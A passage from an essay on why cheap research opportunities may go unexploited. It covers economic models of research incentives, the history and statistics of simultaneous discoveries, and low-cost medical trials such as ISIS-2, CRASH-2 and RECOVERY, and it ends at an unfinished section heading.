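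The objection is strong only where many people can see an opportunity, act on it, and keep enough of the gain to make the effort worthwhile. Share trading comes close to meeting these conditions, because anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can buy it, and the buying raises the price. Research has no such mechanism, because unsolved problems have no market price. A scientist who thinks a field is overcrowded can't bet against it, and can work on only a few of the questions it neglects.

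### Searching has to pay

Some opportunities must survive even in financial markets. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), model traders who can either pay for information about an asset's future return or just watch its price. Informed traders move the price when they trade, which reveals part of what they know. If the price revealed everything, nobody would gain by paying for information, so everyone would stop. But then the price would contain no information, and somebody would gain by paying again. The market can settle only at what they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough to compensate the traders who pay for information.

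In their main example, prices become more accurate as information gets cheaper. Random changes in the asset's supply make prices harder to interpret, but they also lead more traders to become informed, and the two effects cancel exactly. So the accuracy of prices depends only on the cost and quality of the information and on how willing traders are to take risks.

We should also expect research opportunities to go untaken when they cost too much to find. Suppose it takes $50,000 of a scientist's time to search an obscure literature for a promising idea, and one search in ten succeeds. Scientists will search only if a find is worth at least $500,000 to them. Ideas worth less than that will go unused, even if each would take only a week to carry out once somebody had pointed it out. Nobody makes a mistake by leaving them, because most of the cost is in the search, but an observer who hears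 only about the week of work will think everyone else missed something obvious.

### Impossible to exploit and still badly served

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, accepts much of the efficient-market argument in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), but he denies that it shows society is doing well. He argues that a system can serve people badly even when a newcomer couldn't profit by doing better. Many charities, for example, do little good per dollar, so a new charity could easily be more cost-effective. It could not expect to raise more money, though, because donors mostly don't give on that basis.

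He applies the same idea to science. Researchers compete hard for grants, publications and prestige, so few of these rewards go unclaimed, but useful results that bring none of them can go unclaimed for decades.

Yudkowsky sorts the causes into three groups. In some cases the people who decide don't benefit from a good decision, as when a committee chooses research on behalf of patients. In others, the people who know which option is better can't convince those who would pay for it. The third group, which he considers the most important, is arrangements that everyone would like to leave but nobody can leave on their own. Kling, in *Scott Alexander on Eliezer Yudkowsky*, quotes the example of people who dislike Facebook but stay because their friends are there. A scientist who dislikes the prestige of certain journals faces a similar problem, because employers will still judge candidates by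 where they publish.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a missed opportunity is his treatment of his wife's winter depression. The bright lamp that doctors usually recommend had not helped her, according to Slate Star Codex. Yudkowsky reasoned that far more light might work, so he filled their home with bulbs and reported that her symptoms improved. The bulbs cost about $600, according to the blogger trentbrick's *Book Review*.

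Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* describes how he treated his wife's seasonal depression by filling their home with many more light bulbs. One patient's recovery is weak evidence that the treatment works, but the idea was cheap to test. Companies had little incentive to test it because they can't patent the use of more light bulbs. Yudkowsky tried it to help his wife. In 2022 researchers published a trial of the treatment, which they said the book had inspired and Yudkowsky had helped fund. This suggests that nobody had run the trial earlier because it needed someone with an unusual reason to pursue it.

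Critics of Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* mostly object that it gives too much confidence to people who think they have seen what experts missed. Bayesian Investor, in a mixed review, thinks Yudkowsky goes "a bit overboard in attacking the outside view". Taking the outside view means asking how often other people in the same position turned out to be right, and most amateurs who believe they have beaten the experts are wrong. Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* is far more favourable and praises the book's account of how bureaucracies fail.

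Yudkowsky makes part of the critics' point himself. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, one of the book's chapters, he describes people who attack problems they had no chance of exploiting, assuming that "they can win just by doing better on the axis they care about". He calls this the Free Energy Fallacy. A more serious weakness is that his three causes are too broad to predict well which kinds of research will be neglected. Almost every institution, including those that work well, has some decision-makers who don't benefit from their decisions. Economists have done more to identify neglected kinds of research beforehand, by asking who gets the reward.

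### How much of the reward a company keeps

When a company does research, other companies learn from it, but its competitors may also lose sales. Unless a study separates these opposite effects, its estimate of the research's value to society can be badly wrong. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated them for American companies. (Nicholas Bloom also worked on the figures for chips and crops.) They used each company's patents to find others working on similar technology, and its sales to find others competing for the same customers. They also used changes in tax breaks for research to help distinguish cause from coincidence. The benefits to other companies were much larger than the losses to competitors, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid.

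*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the study with data up to 2015 and 1,985 companies. It estimated that an extra dollar of research returned 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the company itself. Society's return was about four times the company's, up from three times in the older data. The effect of other companies' research on a company's market value is less certain. The estimate fell by two-thirds when the paper used tax changes to isolate that effect, while the estimated effect on productivity hardly changed.

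On these figures, a company keeps a little under a quarter of what its research is worth. If the same share applies to a scientist searching the obscure literature, they could sensibly leave finds worth up to about $2 million to everyone untouched, because they would get less than $500,000.

But a uniform shortfall would not explain why some questions attract so much less research than others. If companies kept a quarter of the value of every project, they would do too little research overall but still start with the best projects. The study also covers only companies with patents, the ones best able to keep some of the reward, so it can't show what happens to research that nobody can patent.

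### Why researchers crowd together

Researchers can choose the wrong problems even if they receive the full value of what they discover. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) argue that this happens because nobody owns an unsolved problem. An inventor can patent a solution but can't stop others from working on the same problem before it is solved.

Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. One problem is worth $10 million and the other $7 million, and each researcher has a 50% chance of solving whichever they choose. If both work on the $10 million problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 75%, so each expects half of $7.5 million, or $3.75 million. Switching to the other problem would bring an expected $3.5 million, so neither switches. If they split up, though, the two problems together would yield $8.5 million on average.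 The second researcher to join the $10 million problem expects $3.75 million, but $1.25 million of that is taken from the first researcher's expected payoff.

Competition also leads researchers to solve the best problems too soon. A good problem keeps its value, so a planner would leave some for later, but an individual researcher has no reason to wait because somebody else will take it. When one team wins, the losers have to start again elsewhere and lose what they spent entering the field. Using estimates of patent values, Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly calculated that competition delivers between 17% and 28% of the value that an ideal allocation would.

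That figure is not strong evidence that good opportunities are being neglected. In the version of the model behind the calculation, new problems keep arriving, and competing researchers solve the same ones at the same rate as the planner would. The whole loss comes from researchers repeatedly switching fields. Problems below a certain value pile up unsolved, but the planner would leave those alone too, because there aren't enough researchers to work on everything. Ease also attracts researchers, just as value does. If two problems are worth the same and one is easier, too many people work on the easier one. This kind of competition is therefore least likely to leave behind an opportunity that is easy, valuable and visible.

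The two economists deliberately assume that researchers keep the same share of the value of every solution, and their conclusion depends on this assumption. In reality the share varies enormously. Suppose one result would be worth $100 million to society but its discoverer could keep only $2 million, while an equally difficult one would be worth $10 million and its discoverer could keep $5 million. Researchers will crowd into the second and leave the first alone. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) found a similar distortion in their model, with companies racing for easy projects of little value and taking on difficult ones where they can keep more of the benefit. In his 2023 lecture *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu argued that differences in profit margins, and in side effects that companies don't pay for, can push invention systematically in the wrong direction.

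### Where neglect should gather

If able people follow rewards, cheap opportunities should be rare where discoverers can keep a good share of the value, and more common where that is difficult. This claim is more precise than either view of research, and evidence could show it to be wrong.

A company that proves a new use for an old, off-patent medicine can't stop competitors from selling the same pills, so it has little reason to pay for the trial. Even when a patent is available, companies have less reason to fund slow research, because the patent's twenty years usually run from the application. If testing takes fifteen years, the company has only five years of protected sales left. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found that companies ran fewer trials for cancers whose patients tend to survive longer, where it takes longer to show that a drug works. A young scientist on a three-year contract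 has a similar reason to avoid slow projects.

Questions that fall between fields are probably also neglected, partly because few people can recognise them and partly because researchers get credit from colleagues in their own field. A programmer who speeds up a biologist's software has done nothing that computer scientists would consider new. Writing up failed experiments brings even less credit. It saves other laboratories from repeating them, but the laboratory has to do the work of writing them up, and its competitors benefit.

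Conversely, a well-funded search for cheap opportunities among new, patentable drugs for common diseases, or in chip design, should find few, because large companies already employ people to look there. Drug companies can patent new drugs, yet they seldom test new protein targets. A patent on a drug usually doesn't cover the protein it acts on, so the first company to show that a target works also helps competitors who make a different drug for it. Part of the reward for testing a new target is therefore hard to keep as well.

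Scientists also care about more than rewards, and some will take up an unprofitable question because it interests them or because a relative is ill. Even a few such people can use up a small stock of opportunities. The prediction is therefore about where neglect is more common, so a single neglected question in a lucrative field would not refute it.

Famous successes would be a poor test of this, because they have the same hindsight problem as the chemist's 10,000 compounds, and cheap ideas that fail usually leave no record. Bryan and Lemus point out that correcting the direction of research would require knowing about inventions that people could have made but didn't, and ordinary patent and paper records don't contain this. A fair test requires listing the apparent opportunities first, then trying them all and counting the failures.

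## What do simultaneous discoveries say about neglect?

Sociologists use the term multiple discoveries, or multiples, for cases where several people make the same discovery at about the same time. Multiples often leave a record because the discoverers argue over the credit, whereas failed ideas rarely leave one. If two teams independently reach the same result within months, the field was evidently not neglecting it. If most discoveries were like this, people would be finding ideas soon after they became possible, and few cheap opportunities could remain.

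### The case for inevitability

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at roughly the same time. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*. One example it gives is Neptune, whose existence two scientists predicted in 1846. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor.

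The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, claiming that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, the discoveries that need a special explanation are the ones that only one person made. As Brooke summarised the argument in the London Review of Books, these are multiples that were forestalled, because rivals on the way to the same result stopped when they heard the news.

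Merton's evidence included Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century physicist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists made them again without knowing of his work, sometimes decades later. Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

Merton later stated the claim more carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), writing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. People who think opportunities are being neglected can accept this, since they think attention is what's missing.

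### Were they the same discovery?

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that many of the listed multiples were not the same invention. Several people in England and America invented a typewriter, for instance, but two machines that both print letters may work quite differently. If one inventor had never lived, the other's machine would not have been an exact replacement.

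The objection weakens the idea of inevitability more than it weakens the argument about neglect, because people who invented different typewriters were still working on the same problem.

Some multiples remain even under a strict definition of sameness. *Re-inventing Willis* traces a small family of mathematical models and counts a rediscovery only where somebody reached the same result by the same mathematics. Almost everything in the family was discovered at least twice. Bienaymé and Cournot described the branching process, a model of how family lines grow or die out, in the 1840s, and at least five other people or groups reinvented it over the following century. Rediscoveries were already known in this field when it was chosen, so the paper can't show how common they are elsewhere.

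The same is true of the famous lists of simultaneous discoveries. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they prove only that such discoveries can happen, because nobody counted the discoveries that had a single discoverer.

### Price's apples

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price tried to get around this problem with a simple model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). In it, 1,000 blindfolded pickers each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples. There is one picker per apple on average, but some apples get several and others none. The number of pickers per apple follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, so about 37% (1/e) of the apples get no picker.

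The blindfolded pickers find 632 different apples, and more than one picker finds 264 of them. Starting with 1,000 apples is convenient because Merton's list also had 264 cases.

The model also shows why extra researchers may add less than one would expect. Doubling the number of pickers to 2,000 raises the number of apples found from 632 to 865, a gain of only 37%, and still leaves 135 unpicked. This gain corresponds to a λ (the exponent on research effort) of about 0.45. The added pickers are as able and hard-working as the rest, but with more people picking, more of them reach for apples that somebody else has already taken.

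Duplication is common, and in Price's model more than half of the ripe apples get picked in a single round, which seems to count against neglect. But Price assumed that every apple is equally easy to see. Suppose some apples hang at eye level and others behind leaves. A gamma distribution is a standard way to describe such differences. With a shape of 0.5 and the same average of one picker per apple, an apple at the 90th percentile of visibility attracts about 170 times as many pickers as one at the 10th.

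| Pickers per apple | Equally visible | Unequally visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 577 |
| One | 368 | 192 |
| Two | 184 | 96 |
| Three | 61 | 53 |
| Four or more | 19 | 81 |

In both columns there are half as many doubles as singles, so someone who knew only those two numbers could not tell the orchards apart. Yet 368 apples are left when all are equally visible, and 577 when they are not. Triples do differ between the orchards. They are 0.33 times as common as doubles when the apples are equally visible, and 0.56 times as common when they are not.

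Doubling the pickers in the unequal orchard raises the number of apples found from 423 to 553, or 31%, so λ is about 0.39. More apples are left to find, yet extra pickers add less, because most newcomers go for the same conspicuous apples as everyone else.

### What the lists fit

The historical lists have ratios of triples to doubles closer to that of Price's orchard. Ogburn and Thomas's list has 90 doubles and 36 triples, a ratio of 0.40. Merton's has 179 doubles and 51 triples, a ratio of 0.28. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compiled 579 multiples for a 1979 paper, including 449 doubles and 104 triples, a ratio of 0.23. He argued that the kind of chance Price described explained the pattern well.

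The ratio of triples to doubles depends on the average number of pickers per apple as well as on visibility, and nobody knows that average. In Merton's list the ratio is 0.28. If apples are equally visible, that implies about 0.86 pickers per apple, with 43% of apples unpicked. If they are unequal in the way described above, it implies about 0.26 pickers per apple, with 81% unpicked. Discoveries made by four or more people help to choose between the two. Scaled to Merton's 179 doubles, equally visible apples should produce about 13 such discoveries and unequal ones about 22. His list has 34, which is more than either predicts but closer to the unequal case.

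That favours unequal visibility. But historians notice a discovery with six claimants more easily than one with two, and this alone would make any list compiled from biographies overrepresent discoveries with many claimants.

News of a discovery has the opposite effect. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner got a better fit than Price's formula by assuming that each discovery makes another less likely, as would happen if rivals heard about it and gave up. There would then be fewer triples than the number of interested people implies. If a few problems were conspicuous and news traveled fast, the resulting list could resemble one from Price's equal orchard, even though a very different process produced it. Simonton later simulated six versions of the chance process, which produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody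 makes.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, repeated the exercise with four sets of data: Merton's list, Simonton's longer list of 1,434 cases, 880 groups of closely related proteins whose structures several teams had worked out, and 624 groups of breakthrough papers from 1900 to 2020. In all four, they found more discoveries with many discoverers than Price's formula predicts. The protein data matter most here because they come from a nearly complete archive and do not depend on what historians noticed.

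Li and colleagues' method for breakthrough papers is less reliable. It uses the disruption index, the disputed citation measure of whether a paper replaces earlier work, and counts two highly disruptive papers as the same discovery if both displaced the same earlier paper. Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers and Alonzo Church's 1936 paper qualify because each superseded work by Kurt Gödel. So do the DNA papers by James Watson and Francis Crick and by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but those are a poor example of independent discovery because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

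*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that the disruptiveness index can also miss a breakthrough when one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, because it then treats later work citing both papers as relying on older sources.

The long tail that Li and colleagues found is at least as much evidence of neglect as of their conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable. We would expect such a tail if researchers concentrated on a few questions and gave many others no attention.

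### How often scientists collide

Unlike the old lists, modern surveys and databases can count all discoveries, not just the multiples. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists. Clancy reports that 63% said another scientist had published their result first at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%.

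The best figures come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, could therefore find teams that had worked out the same protein's structure without knowing about each other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

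Structural biologists expect to be scooped far more often than they are. The 822 whom Hill and Stein surveyed estimated, on average, a 27% chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted their own paper. The rate estimated from the archive is about 3%.

Other measures of simultaneous discovery are lower still. Michaël Bikard, of the business school INSEAD, looked for "idea twins", pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same bracket. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, which holds about 29 million papers. He writes in INSEAD Knowledge that some of these twins are more alike than others. His method also undercounts, because it misses teams that abandoned their projects after another team beat them to the discovery. Clancy calculates that formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of successful American patent applications.

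All of these figures are far from the 42% in Price's orchard, which is the share of found apples that have more than one picker. If the figure is 5%, each apple attracts an average of only about 0.1 pickers in a given period, and doubling the number of pickers would raise the number of apples found by about 90%, so λ would be roughly 0.93.

This is probably too optimistic, because Hill and Stein's main count excludes teams that lost before they had uploaded anything, and near-ties, where the two structures came out less than two weeks apart. Competition can also waste effort without producing a visible tie. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) found that teams finished structures of the most promising proteins more than two months faster than those of the least promising, but did them less well. Other scientists then had to redo many of them. At $120,000 a structure, Hill and Stein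 estimate that improving this rushed work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

But a losing team's work is not all wasted. Confirming a result has some value, losing papers received 44% of each pair's citations, and teams that lost early often added new structures or studied what the protein does.

The low collision rate doesn't by itself show neglect, because researchers can avoid one another's topics. If researchers picked apples at random, 0.1 researchers per apple would leave 90% of the apples on the tree. But if 1,000 researchers each took a different one of 1,000 apples, there would be no multiples and nothing left over. Structural biologists are secretive about current work, but they know one another's specialities and can stay out of a rival's territory. So rare multiples could mean that most good questions get no attention, that scientists divide the questions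 sensibly, or that most of the remaining questions are not worth pursuing.

### Which discoveries have a second discoverer

Some discoveries are much more likely than others to attract competing teams. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only facts known before anyone started work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. Structures that teams raced for received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

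A 60% difference is much smaller than the 170-fold gap in the unequal orchard. But predicted citations capture only part of what attracts a team, and the comparison leaves out proteins that nobody chose to study, because they aren't in the archive.

Clancy calculates that if a discoverer drops an idea and somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, which he thinks plausible for a plainly important idea, the chance that it is still unpublished falls to 12%. He assumes that the yearly chance of publication stays constant, but it could rise as the surrounding knowledge fills in or fall as the field moves on. He concludes that if one researcher drops an important-looking idea, others will probably find it, and that the ideas most at risk of being lost are those whose importance becomes clear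 only afterwards.

Simultaneous discoveries are therefore some evidence against the view that opportunities are being neglected. A problem that many specialists consider important and have the tools to attack is unlikely to stay open for decades merely because nobody tried.

Some scientists work on less conspicuous problems because that is their job. Hill and Stein describe publicly funded structural genomics groups, whose task is to determine the structures of as wide a variety of proteins as possible. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of other researchers' structures. This work brings little credit, and it exists because funders pay for broad coverage directly.

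### When scientists could not hear each other

If ripe ideas were inevitable, scientists who lost contact with each other should have gone on making the same discoveries. The First World War was a rough test of this. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists' citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. In a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger that Clancy describes, the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. Different titles do not prove that either side missed anything important, and some of the difference may have arisen because wartime governments pushed scientists towards particular topics.

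Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades during the Cold War, and Soviet schools developed whole areas that few Americans touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years, and that he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. It turned out that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. If Merton's argument is right, a gap like this should hardly ever occur, because American mathematicians were numerous and able, and some were looking for the answers.

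It is harder to say how much American mathematicians had missed overall. They cited Soviet work much more once the isolation ended. But as Clancy reads Borjas and Doran's study, the total number of mathematics papers and the citations to them changed little. Either the most important Soviet ideas had already reached the Americans, or the Americans had found them independently, or the ideas they had missed were interesting but not very valuable.

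## How many cheap medical trials are left undone?

Scientists tend to make the same discovery at about the same time when many of them want the answer and the first to find it gets the credit. Drug repurposing, the use of an existing medicine for a disease it was not approved for, offers much weaker rewards, so if missed cheap opportunities are common anywhere, they should be common here. Randomised trials also show fairly clearly which ideas worked.

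### Who would pay for the trial?

A company that proves a new use for an off-patent drug keeps little of the reward, because competitors can sell the same drug. It can sometimes patent the new use, but such patents are hard to enforce because pharmacists usually dispense the cheapest version without knowing which disease the patient has. According to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of Every Cure, an American charity that looks for new uses for old drugs, 80% of FDA-approved drugs are off-patent and unprofitable.

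Some makers of old drugs do help test them. Smith, Elwood and colleagues (2014), in *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, describe how independent researchers ran the trials that established aspirin as a heart medicine, while its manufacturer Bayer mostly supplied pills. By 2013 Bayer was also the main sponsor of a large aspirin trial. But Bayer owns a famous brand, and the makers of most old drugs have nothing comparable to sell.

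Companies also neglect slow trials of patented drugs, as Budish, Roin and Williams found for cancer in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* Cancer trials usually continue until enough patients have died to show a difference in survival, so they are short for advanced cancers and long for early ones. In one of their examples, a trial followed men with advanced prostate cancer for about 13 months, while another followed men with early prostate cancer for about nine years. Companies invest even less in preventing cancer than in treating early cancers.

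Early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs, which would also explain the pattern. Two comparisons count against this. Publicly funded trials are less skewed towards short projects than company-funded ones. And companies invest heavily in research on leukaemias and other blood cancers even when patients live a long time, because regulators accept earlier signs of success, such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays. They assumed that extra research on early cancers would have been about as productive as research on blood cancers, which nobody can check.

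### Three large, simple trials

A few researchers have found other sponsors and tested old drugs on thousands of patients. The best-known examples are ISIS-2 (published in 1988), which tested treatments for heart attacks; CRASH-2 (2010), which tested a drug for bleeding after injury; and RECOVERY, which began testing treatments for Covid-19 in Britain in March 2020. The table gives deaths within four or five weeks, but for ISIS-2 it counts only those from heart and blood vessel disease.

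| Trial and treatment | Patients compared | Hospitals | Deaths, treated | Deaths, untreated | Patients treated per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS-2, aspirin | 17,187 | 417 | 9.4% | 11.8% | 41 |
| ISIS-2, aspirin and streptokinase | 8,592 | 417 | 8.0% | 13.2% | 19 |
| CRASH-2, tranexamic acid | 20,127 | 274 | 14.5% | 16.0% | 67 |
| RECOVERY, dexamethasone | 6,425 | 176 | 22.9% | 25.7% | 36 |

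In ISIS-2, half the patients received aspirin and half a placebo. Within each half, doctors also gave half the patients streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots, and the rest another placebo. Every patient therefore helped test both treatments.

The German company Behringwerke, which made streptokinase, agreed to supply the drugs and pay £2 million. Its accountant then pointed out that streptokinase was not under patent, and the company tried to buy its way out of the contract. Richard Peto, one of the trial's leaders, refused to release it. Some doctors expected the trial to fail. One expert told Peto he was certain that aspirin would not help during a heart attack, then changed his practice when the results came out. Among British cardiologists who answered a survey, the share who routinely used clot-dissolving drugs rose from 2% in 1987 to 68% in 1989.

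Aspirin was a cheap opportunity that people noticed but were slow to take. An American general practitioner, Laurence Craven, was recommending it to prevent heart attacks in the 1950s, though for the wrong reason. In 1968 a British haematologist showed that small doses made platelets, the blood cells that start clots, less sticky. Peto pooled six trials in 1980 and found a clear benefit for people who had already had a heart attack, but a large trial of aspirin given during a heart attack did not come until 1988.

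The delay for tranexamic acid was longer. Researchers first described the drug in 1966, and surgeons had used it for decades to limit blood loss, according to *CRASH-2 Study of Tranexamic Acid to Treat Bleeding in Trauma Patients*. But no large trial tested it on people with serious injuries until CRASH-2. Guerriero, Cairns and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Administering Tranexamic Acid to Bleeding Trauma Patients* that each extra year of life costs only about $48 in Tanzania, $66 in India and $64 in Britain.

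### Why they cost so little

ISIS-2 cost about £116 per patient, or perhaps £350 in today's money, not counting the donated drugs. RECOVERY cost about $500 per patient, by a commonly quoted estimate. The review *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* found that six of the large pandemic trials had together raised over $100 million and recruited more than 100,000 patients, or roughly $1,000 per patient. For comparison, Moore and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the trials behind new drugs approved in the United States between 2015 and 2017 typically cost $48 million each and about $41,000 per patient.

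The cheap trials collected very little information. The ISIS team had learned from an earlier trial that they needed only four or five facts about each patient at the start and a single page at discharge. Doctors enrolled patients by telephone. RECOVERY used a short web form and took deaths from health service records. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* reports that RECOVERY began recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted the plan. A company testing a new drug has to document unknown side effects, so it pays hospitals for many more visits, scans and blood tests, and sends staff to check the records.

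RECOVERY also compared several treatments with the same usual-care group. Testing four drugs this way takes five groups of patients, instead of the eight needed for separate trials.

Part of the difference in cost comes from expenses that the trials' budgets left out. Health service staff enrolled and treated patients in RECOVERY as part of their ordinary work, and the ISIS-2 team ran its trial from a small, rent-free university room. The cheap trials also measured death within a few weeks, which happens quickly and is easy to count. A trial of a treatment for arthritis or depression needs repeated assessments over months, so it would cost more even with simple forms.

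Three leaders of the ISIS trials say growing regulation has made trials smaller, more complex and more expensive, with no real gain in patients' safety.

### How many treatments fail

People remember ISIS-2 and CRASH-2 because those trials succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often such trials work. RECOVERY is better evidence because its organisers published the failures as well as the successes. They chose treatments that looked promising and tested them on patients admitted to hospital. The results for adults with Covid-19 were as follows.

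| Result | Treatments |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | dexamethasone, tocilizumab, baricitinib |
| Fewer deaths in some patients only | casirivimab with imdevimab (patients who had made no antibodies of their own), sotrovimab (patients with a lot of virus protein in their blood) |
| No clear benefit | hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir–ritonavir, azithromycin, convalescent plasma, aspirin, colchicine, dimethyl fumarate, empagliflozin, molnupiravir, nirmatrelvir–ritonavir |
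| More deaths | higher doses of steroids, in patients who needed little or no oxygen |

Three of the sixteen treatments clearly worked, and two more probably helped some patients. The nirmatrelvir–ritonavir comparison included fewer than 150 patients, too few to show whether the drug worked. Of the five cheap drugs that had long been off-patent (dexamethasone, hydroxychloroquine, azithromycin, aspirin and colchicine), only dexamethasone worked. The other two clear successes, tocilizumab and baricitinib, were expensive branded drugs whose makers had good reason to pay for trials themselves.

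The trials of hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin for Covid-19 were worth their cost even though they found no clear benefit, because they gave doctors a reason to stop using the drugs. Early enthusiasm for both drugs was misplaced. Doctors around the world were already prescribing hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, when the RECOVERY trial found that 27% of patients given it died, compared with 25% of those given usual care. Ivermectin, which treats parasitic worms, became popular partly because of a study that its publisher later withdrew over doubts about the data. In TOGETHER, a trial of 1,358 outpatients in Brazil, 14.7% of patients who took ivermectin needed hospital care or a long stay in an emergency room, compared with 16.3% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

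The London research unit behind CRASH-2 has a mixed record too. Its first large trial found that steroids, which some doctors had given for decades after head injuries, raised the death rate from 17.9% to 21.1%. Its later trials found that tranexamic acid reduced deaths from bleeding after childbirth, had an uncertain benefit after head injury and had no benefit for bleeding in the gut.

The lowest success rate comes from Kaplan and Irvin's 2015 study of large heart disease trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since better standard care also leaves less room for new treatments to improve on it. For comparison, about 12% of the drugs that companies begin testing in people eventually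 win approval, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

### Two trials still to be run

Metformin is a diabetes drug that costs a few cents a pill, and some researchers hope it slows ageing. In the mid-2010s the geneticist Nir Barzilai and colleagues proposed a trial called TAME, which would give metformin or a placebo to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes. Its supporters estimated that it would cost $30 million to $50 million, and in 2026 it had still not begun.

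The case for metformin as an anti-aging drug is weaker than it was a decade ago. Much of the excitement came from a study in which people with diabetes who took metformin seemed to outlive people without diabetes. Later studies haven't consistently reproduced that result, according to mindbodygreen's *Could This Common Diabetes Drug Actually Change How We Age?*, which summarizes a recent review. In one trial, metformin lowered the risk of diabetes but did not reduce cancer, heart disease or deaths. In another, it did not improve physical performance in older people with muscle loss. The evidence in animals is better. Male monkeys given the drug for 40 months had brains that looked about six years younger than those of untreated monkeys.

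Public money has gone to other candidates. Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026) describes a trial of rapamycin, semaglutide and dapagliflozin in 726 adults, with up to $38 million in US government funding, or up to about $52,000 per participant. The researchers will track participants' mobility, memory and biological markers for three years, because a trial that measured lifespan would take decades.

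The evidence that shingles vaccination prevents dementia is much stronger. In *Nature* in 2025, Eyting and colleagues compared people born just before and just after the cutoff for vaccine eligibility in Wales. When Wales introduced the vaccine in 2013, people born on or after 2 September 1933 became eligible and slightly older people never did. Almost nobody born in the week before that date received the vaccine, compared with 47% of those born in the week after. The two groups should otherwise be nearly identical, so a difference in dementia between them probably comes from the vaccine. Over seven years, vaccination lowered the chance of a dementia diagnosis by an estimated 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth. The plausible range was wide, from 0.6 to 7.1 points, and most of the benefit appeared in women.

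Wales was using an older vaccine, Zostavax, which is no longer available in the United States. Studies of its replacement, Shingrix, also find less dementia among vaccinated people. WTOP News' *Shingles Vaccine (Shingrix) Linked to Lower Dementia Risk, Study Finds* (2026) reports a 33% difference among 1.5 million older Americans. These studies are less convincing than the Welsh one, because people who choose vaccination tend to be healthier already. HealthDay's *Risk for Dementia Reduced With Receipt of Herpes Zoster Vaccine* (2026) reports a study of 509,926 people admitted to nursing facilities, of whom only 1.7% received the vaccine within a year. Of those vaccinated, 18.8% developed dementia, compared with 24.6% of the rest. The researchers adjusted for 57 characteristics, but their own checks suggested that some bias remained. GSK, which makes Shingrix, paid for the study. The researchers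 recommend a randomised trial next.

Such a trial need not be expensive. Suppose 10% of unvaccinated people in their seventies develop dementia within five years, and the vaccine cuts that to 8%. A trial would need about 7,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $1,500 each, with diagnoses taken from medical records, it would cost about $10 million. A lack of reward only partly explains why nobody has run one. GSK still profits from Shingrix. American health authorities also already recommend the vaccine from age 50, so it would be hard to justify giving older Americans a placebo for five years. Researchers would probably have to work in a country that doesn't offer the vaccine, or vaccinate half the participants a few years later.

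### Matches suggested by computers

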